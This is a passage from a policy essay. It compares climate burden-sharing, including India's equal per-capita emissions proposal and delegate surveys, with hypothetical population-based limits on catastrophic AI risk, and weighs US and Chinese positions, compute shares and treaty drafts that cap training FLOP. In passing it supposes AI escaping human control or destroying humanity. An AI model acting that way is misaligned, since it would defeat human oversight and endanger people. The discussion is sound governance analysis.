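The same survey also asked people which rules they preferred. Lange, Vogt and Ziegler (2006), in *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy*, found that respondents from richer countries were more in favour of equal shares in the long run than those from poorer ones. This was surprising, since most of the other results matched self-interest.

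A later survey found the same pattern. For *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021) contacted 5,840 people, mostly delegates to the conferences in Cancún and Durban, and analysed answers from 329 of them in 112 countries. Respondents divided 100 points among seven burden-sharing rules and could add their own. Fewer than 3 per cent gave all 100 to one rule.

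| Respondents from | Average weight for equal per-capita shares |
|---|---|
| European Union | 20.3% |
| Other industrialised countries and their allies | 19.1% |
| G-77 (excluding the two groups below) | 9.5% |
| Brazil, South Africa and China | 9.2% |
| Small island states | 5.5% |

More than a quarter of all respondents gave equal shares no weight. No Indian delegates took part, although the researchers had contact details for over 60, so the average for India's group excludes the country that invented the proposal.

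Taken at face value, these results contradict the idea that delegates simply favour rules that benefit their own countries. One explanation is that a European delegate can privately endorse equal shares for 2050 without committing their country to pay for them. Another is that delegates from poor countries had better options on the list. Kesternich and colleagues offered rules that divide the effort according to emissions, including emissions since 1990, and these got the highest average weights. A delegate who thinks rich countries owe a debt for past emissions will see equal shares as lenient towards those countries, as the Swiss association did in court.

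Some officials have spoken publicly against their country's apparent interest. At the Washington conference in 2001, Denmark's environment minister, Svend Auken, argued that emissions per person, or at least emission rights, would have to converge. Jung-Sik Koh, a South Korean official, called for a transition to equal emission rights, although South Korea now emits about 12 tonnes a person. Neither statement committed a government to pay anything.

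Self-serving ideas of fairness would have prevented agreement on any formula, so they explain the lack of an agreed rule better than they explain the defeat of per-capita entitlements in particular. Governments agreed on Kyoto's targets without a formula, by bargaining over each country's number.

### Whether the rule was too unfair

The philosophical objections to equal shares are serious, especially the objection that people need warmth and transport rather than emissions themselves. If those objections had caused the proposal to fail, rules that answered them should have done better, and rules with weaker justifications should have done worse.

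Greenhouse Development Rights took account of poverty and past emissions, but no government proposed it as a treaty. Grandfathering has little support among scholars, as Méjean and colleagues observe, yet states often use it to divide scarce resources, as in the European Union's milk quotas and most tradable fishing quotas. Both Kyoto and the 1992 convention started from past emissions.

Many complaints about fairness were also complaints about cost. Méjean and colleagues record the objection that equal shares burden industrialised countries much more than developing ones and so violate the idea of comparable effort. A rich government can state this as a principle, but it would have no reason to raise it if equal shares cost it little.

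The proposal lost some of its natural supporters, including Baer and Athanasiou, because they considered it unfair. But they wanted rich countries to pay more, which would have made a treaty even harder to reach.

### Which explanations are enough

The table shows whether each explanation accounts for the outcome ("Yes") in each of the main cases. In the ozone and asylum cases, the outcome was that states accepted a rule based partly on population.

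| Case | Size of the bill | Right to refuse | Fear of property rights | Divided developing countries | Self-serving fairness | Unfair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's proposal, 1991 | partly | partly | no | yes | partly | no |
| Kyoto, 1997 | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | no |
| Carbon budgets, 2009 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Equity framework, 2013 | no | partly | no | yes | yes | no |
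| Ozone threshold, 1987–90 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| EU asylum shares, 2015 | partly | yes | no | no | no | no |

Every explanation has some evidence against it, but a large net loss combined with the right to refuse would have been enough to prevent a binding treaty. Even if every developing country had supported equal shares, nobody had worried about property and all the philosophers had agreed, the United States would still have faced a bill of well over $100 billion a year, and a third of the Senate plus one could have rejected the treaty. Neither condition is enough alone, because a country that can refuse has no reason to if joining costs it little, and a country with a large bill has to find another way out if it cannot refuse.

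Division among developing countries was enough to remove equal per-capita shares from the negotiations in 1991. It cannot explain the whole period, because African governments revived the idea in 1997 and Germany's chancellor did so in 2007. Fears about property rights, self-serving views of fairness and real defects in the per-capita rule were contributing causes. They slowed agreement and gave governments respectable reasons for a refusal that the money at stake already made likely.

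Better evidence could help distinguish between some of these explanations. Internal US government papers from 1991 and 1997 would show whether officials calculated the cost of equal shares before rejecting them or dismissed the principle without calculating it. A survey of delegates, which would need to include Indians, could test whether telling a randomly chosen group what each rule would cost their countries changes their idea of fairness.

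Countries whose interests have changed offer another test of whether self-interest explains their positions, since the ethical case for equal shares did not change with their emissions. As self-interest would predict, China supported convergence in 1991, when it would have gained, and was sceptical by 2007, when it would have lost. The European Union now has less to lose than it did and would pay only about $10 billion a year, but it has not taken up the proposal. Either Europeans have other objections, or they see no point in proposing a rule that both China and the United States would refuse.

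## Whether leading AI states would accept population-based risk limits

Dangerous AI, like carbon dioxide, can harm people everywhere, whichever country it comes from. Many researchers fear that advanced AI could kill people on a global scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. If governments agreed to limit this risk without eliminating it, they would have to decide how much of it each country could create.

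### Dividing a risk by population

A population-based risk limit is a cap on the catastrophic AI risk a state may create, set by its share of world population:

*country's limit = share of world population × yearly risk that the world tolerates*

Suppose governments would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, or about 1 per cent over a century. American regulators use the same annual figure as a benchmark for severe damage to the core of a single nuclear reactor. If this risk were divided by population, the United States, with 4.2 per cent of the world's people, would have an annual limit of about 4 in a million. China's would be 17 in a million and India's 18. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is almost exactly the sum of all countries' limits, which is 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000.

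Nobody measures how much AI risk each country creates. The nearest substitute is computing power, because training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips.

| | Share of world population | Risk limit (chances in a million a year) | Share of AI compute | Compute relative to equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 4 | 72% | 17 |
| China | 17% | 17 | about 10% | 0.6 |
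| India | 18% | 18 | under 2% | about 0.1 |
| Everyone else | 61% | 61 | about 16% | 0.3 |

The American and Chinese compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. India's comes from Basis Point Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI*, which puts the combined US and Chinese share at only about 60 per cent. Smuggling makes China's share particularly uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of compute based on Nvidia's H100 chip) by the end of 2025. But no plausible correction would bring the US share of compute close to the US share of world population.

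If risk is proportional to compute and the world already runs exactly the risk it will tolerate, population-based limits would require the United States to cut its risk by 94 per cent, while China could increase its own by 70 per cent and India by far more. China was in a similar position on carbon dioxide in 1991, when its emissions were about 0.6 times its equal share, and it supported convergence that year.

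China's advantage disappears if AI is as dangerous as many researchers think. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5 per cent a year, more than 50 times the limit in the example. China's share, a tenth of that risk, would be roughly 30 times its allowance, and even India could exceed its own. No country would have unused allowances to sell, for the same reason that equal shares of a nearly exhausted carbon budget stopped helping developing countries.

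### How treaty drafts set limits

No government or published treaty draft appears to have proposed dividing AI risk by population. Existing proposals mostly limit the size of training runs, and the limits are the same for every country.

Scher and Abecassis's group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that limits training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each took four to five times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to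 reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

These limits apply to each training run, so a country with a billion people gets no larger run than a country with a million. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, so it leaves no allowance to divide by population. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that governments routinely guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely. A population rule matters only if governments accept some level of risk, and the people most worried about AI are the least willing to do that.

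Power under the draft also depends on AI capability. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, which could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. The draft is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to India's climate proposals, although, unlike that treaty, it would bind the two leading states as strictly as other members.

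*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes a global ceiling on training compute, which governments would enforce through chip supply, licensing and controls built into hardware.

Other researchers have considered limits stated directly as probabilities. In 2024, the AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that AI companies define how much risk is too much, but use that figure mainly to decide which capabilities a model must not have without stronger safeguards. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They proposed thresholds for companies and did not divide a world total of acceptable risk among states.

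### What governments have said

The United States has repeatedly rejected global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said at the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the country "totally reject[s]" international control of AI (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). At India's AI summit in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). That June, Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with other countries on some security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

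CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes an American strategy of exporting the country's chips, models and standards until they become the world's default. A treaty that gave most AI allowances to people in other countries would work directly against that strategy.

The United States has not accepted binding limits at home either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

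China has been much more supportive of international governance. At the Security Council in 2025, it supported a central role for the UN. Its July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan called for risk assessment and for help with AI infrastructure in poorer countries, but did not propose a ceiling on risk. China also wants a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation. None of these steps has so far required China to build less AI.

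In its statement to the Security Council, India called for the benefits of AI to be "accessible to all" (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). According to *India emerges as key player in global AI ecosystem* (2026), a news agency report, 91 countries have adopted the New Delhi Declaration that came out of India's 2026 summit. India has argued in climate talks since 1991 that others had used up its share of the atmosphere, but it has no similar complaint about AI, where its problem is having too little of the technology.

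Other governments seem to have the same priority. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Tanner and colleagues also report that the United States sent working-level officials, and that the UN's scientific panel on AI deliberately made no policy recommendations.

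### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China have made a little more progress. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one refers to AI. Neither passage mentions a limit.

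BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Other reports quote Trump as saying "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and the two did not discuss what superintelligence means. On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chip sales to China just before the summit.

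AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the most specific result, which came from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Even if both governments keep to it, this is a rule about conduct that burdens them about equally and doesn't require them to count anything.

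### Climate obstacles that carry over

No government has negotiated over a population-based risk limit, so forecasts of how states would respond are inferences from what they have said about other rules and what they would give up under this one.

Transfers would again be a serious problem, and their size would depend on how the treaty defined a catastrophe. In the example, the United States needs allowances for another 68 chances in a million. Suppose an allowance costs as much as the expected harm it permits, with each life valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules. If a catastrophe means the death of everyone on Earth, each chance in a million amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, and the United States would owe about $5.6 trillion a year. If it means 10 million deaths, the United States would owe $6.8 billion a year. By comparison, under equal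 shares of carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne, it would pay about $170 billion.

China would hold about a tenth of the unused allowances, which it could sell to American companies or use to catch up. In the climate example, China pays more than the United States, so both have an interest in refusing. Under a risk limit their interests would conflict, and the objection American senators raised to Kyoto, that it would subsidise economic competitors, would be much stronger.

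The two countries that lead in AI can refuse to join a treaty, as any state can. They have about 82 per cent of AI compute, on Epoch AI's figures, but produce about 45 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A climate treaty without them would still cover more than half of those emissions, whereas an AI treaty without them would cover less than a fifth of compute.

Governments would probably be more afraid of creating rights to impose risk than they were of creating rights to emit at Kyoto. A tonne of carbon dioxide does almost no harm by itself, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the annual risk of human extinction would permit 830,000 expected deaths a year. Any minister who signed would have to explain why foreigners had a right to impose that risk. Trading would make the arrangement even stranger, because India's government would be selling American companies permission to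 endanger people in Brazil.

Poorer states would also be divided. A country of 10 million people would have a risk limit of about 0.12 in a million, too small to host a large AI developer without buying more. That would matter to the Gulf states, where Epoch AI's list of planned computing clusters includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and several large sites in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia opposed India's climate proposal in 1991 and would have a similar reason to oppose this one.

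India and China might not stay allied either. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a study of India's data centre boom, argues that India can no longer be neutral because it hosts foreign compute, uses foreign models and sells AI services to foreign companies. Investors have promised more than $300 billion for Indian data centres in the past year, and much of that capacity will serve customers abroad. A large unused risk allowance would be less valuable to India than that investment if the treaty shrank the American AI industry.

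### No tonne of risk

Inspectors can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, usually to within a few per cent, but even experts who take AI risk seriously disagree about its size by large factors. Scher and colleagues quote estimates of the probability of catastrophe from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, who gave 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and gave 10 to 25 per cent. These are opinions about the whole world over an unspecified period. A treaty would need a yearly figure for each country, accurate enough to distinguish 4 in a million from 17 in a million, and no present method comes close to providing one.

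Every government would have a reason to report a low estimate of the catastrophic risk from its AI systems. Greenhouse Development Rights had a similar problem with forecasts of future emissions, but those forecasts could eventually be compared with actual emissions. A country that claimed a risk of 4 in a million when its true risk was 400 in a million would most likely see no catastrophe for decades, so its estimate would appear accurate.

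Negotiators could instead divide compute, which can at least be counted. But algorithms keep improving, so each year training a model of a given capability takes about a third as many operations as the year before. A compute limit meant to hold capability constant would therefore have to fall by two thirds every year, and after five years it would be less than half a per cent of its starting level. Contraction and convergence would have taken decades to make much smaller reductions. A compute limit would also be the same for careful and reckless developers.

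It is not even clear which country creates a given risk. An American company can train a model at home, run it in an Indian data centre and sell it to a customer in Kenya. A Chinese company can publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and anyone can then download and alter the model. Climate negotiators settled a similar question by counting emissions where they occur. With AI, the damage could begin far from where the model was trained, and each possible rule for assigning the risk would favour a different country.

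National risks also do not simply add up. If American and Chinese developers cut corners on safety because they are racing each other, the total risk depends on their rivalry and cannot be split into an American part and a Chinese part. The two countries could reduce the risk more together than either could alone, which is a reason to negotiate but not to divide the risk by population.

### Few developers and a shared danger

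Much of this makes a population rule harder to apply, but some kind of limit should be easier to agree on for AI than in climate policy. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI), and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). Inspectors would have far fewer places to visit than if they had to check every power station, car and cement works.

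The case for a formula is also weaker because there are few developers. Aubrey Meyer wanted a formula for climate because some 200 governments had to agree. Two governments can bargain over a limit directly and then press others to accept it, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects in its draft.

The state developing the AI would also be in danger. If American AI had a 72 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths would include about 25,000 Americans a year. Lowering that chance by one in a million would save an average of 350 American lives a year, worth $3.5 billion at $10 million each. The United States should then be willing to spend nearly $240 billion a year on getting down to its limit, even if it counted only American lives. In the two-country climate example, self-interest does not justify the cut, because a tonne costs country A $25 to cut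 and saves it only $20.

This reasoning requires leaders to believe the estimate, and it is much weaker if a rival keeps developing AI. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might cause a delay of only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In that case the United States would give up its lead and most of the danger would remain, so its self-interest favours a joint limit with China over a unilateral one.

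### Military value

Governments want AI for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, whereas carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product. An allowance to create AI risk would in practice be partly an allowance for military power, so American generals would see giving India four times the American share as a plan to disarm the United States.

States have occasionally agreed on national shares of military strength. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 among its references. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These shares roughly matched the fleets the countries had or were building. The British Empire had about four times as many people as the United States but got the same tonnage. Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, left the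 treaty system in 1936.

The example suggests how hard it would be to agree on any ratio for AI. Allocating shares by current compute would give the United States seven times China's share, and China would hardly sign such an agreement. The United States would never sign one that allocated shares by population, since China's would then be four times its own. A ban on training runs above a certain size avoids the problem because neither government has to admit that the other deserves more.

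### The best case for acceptance

An advocate of population-based limits could start from the danger to Americans and propose trading to reduce the cost. The United States could meet its limit through the cheapest combination of making AI safer, building less of it and buying allowances. If better safety methods cut the risk from American AI by 94 per cent, the country could keep all its data centres without buying any allowances. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit stated as a probability rewards that kind of work. The United States could also avoid paying China, since other countries would hold 61 of the 68 allowances it needed.

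The advocate's next concession would be to use a per-capita threshold to decide when strict rules apply, as the Montreal Protocol did when it delayed cuts for countries with low consumption per person. The world has about 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, or 2 for every 1,000 people. Based on the national shares above, the United States has about 35 per 1,000 people, China 1.2 and India at most 0.2. A threshold of 1 per 1,000 would put the United States and China under strict rules immediately and give India longer. It would require no payments, and the United States would not have to accept a smaller allowance than China's.

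A single large AI cluster can be dangerous whatever the population of the country that hosts it. Epoch AI estimated that a site planned by the Indian company Reliance would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than half of China's present total. Even with that site, India would have fewer than 1 H100-equivalent per 1,000 people. The ozone treaty let poor countries start late, which did limited damage because CFCs from any one of them made little difference. An AI treaty could safely use a per-person threshold to decide who pays for inspections or who gets subsidised access to models, but it should not use one to exempt any country from the safety limit.

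Poorer states might also have leverage. India and China had it in the ozone talks, and rich countries paid them to join. India could now undermine American chip controls by renting compute to Chinese developers, who are short of it. The United States also needs to build data centers abroad, because it cannot meet American demand for compute at home. Rhodium Group expects India to seek reliable access to the best models, stable tariffs and a role in manufacturing in return. India could also ask for a share of any global limit, though nothing indicates that it wants one.

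Its leverage is modest in any case. The Indian government's national AI programme offers researchers and companies about 38,000 advanced chips (PIB, the government's press office), while the United States has the equivalent of roughly 12 million H100s. The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which is neither poor nor likely to side with China. Countries also compete for data centres, so one that made difficult demands could lose the investment to a neighbour.

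### The best case for refusal

The United States is extremely unlikely to accept a risk limit based purely on population. It has 17 times its equal share of compute, whereas in 1991, when it opposed any emission targets, it emitted 5.4 times its equal share of carbon dioxide. It would have to shrink its AI industry, achieve a very large improvement in safety that nobody could verify, or buy permission from other countries, while China could expand. The US government has "totally" rejected global governance of AI and will not license its own companies. Even if it agreed to the limit, a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate.

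China might find it easier to accept population-based limits, at least in public. It is below the limit its population would give it and will probably stay there for some years, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. While the United States refused, China could support equal shares without giving anything up, and doing so would please developing countries. But China's position on climate convergence changed once its emissions had grown, and because it plans to overtake the United States in AI, it has reason to expect the same to happen again. Any enforceable limit would also require foreign inspectors, which China would dislike.

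A serious accident could change both governments' views of the danger, and Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk. But an accident would be much less likely to lead them to divide the permitted risk by population. After a near-disaster, the obvious demand would be to stop, in every country, whatever had caused it. A rule that still allowed India 18 chances in a million would be hard to defend to anyone, including Indians.
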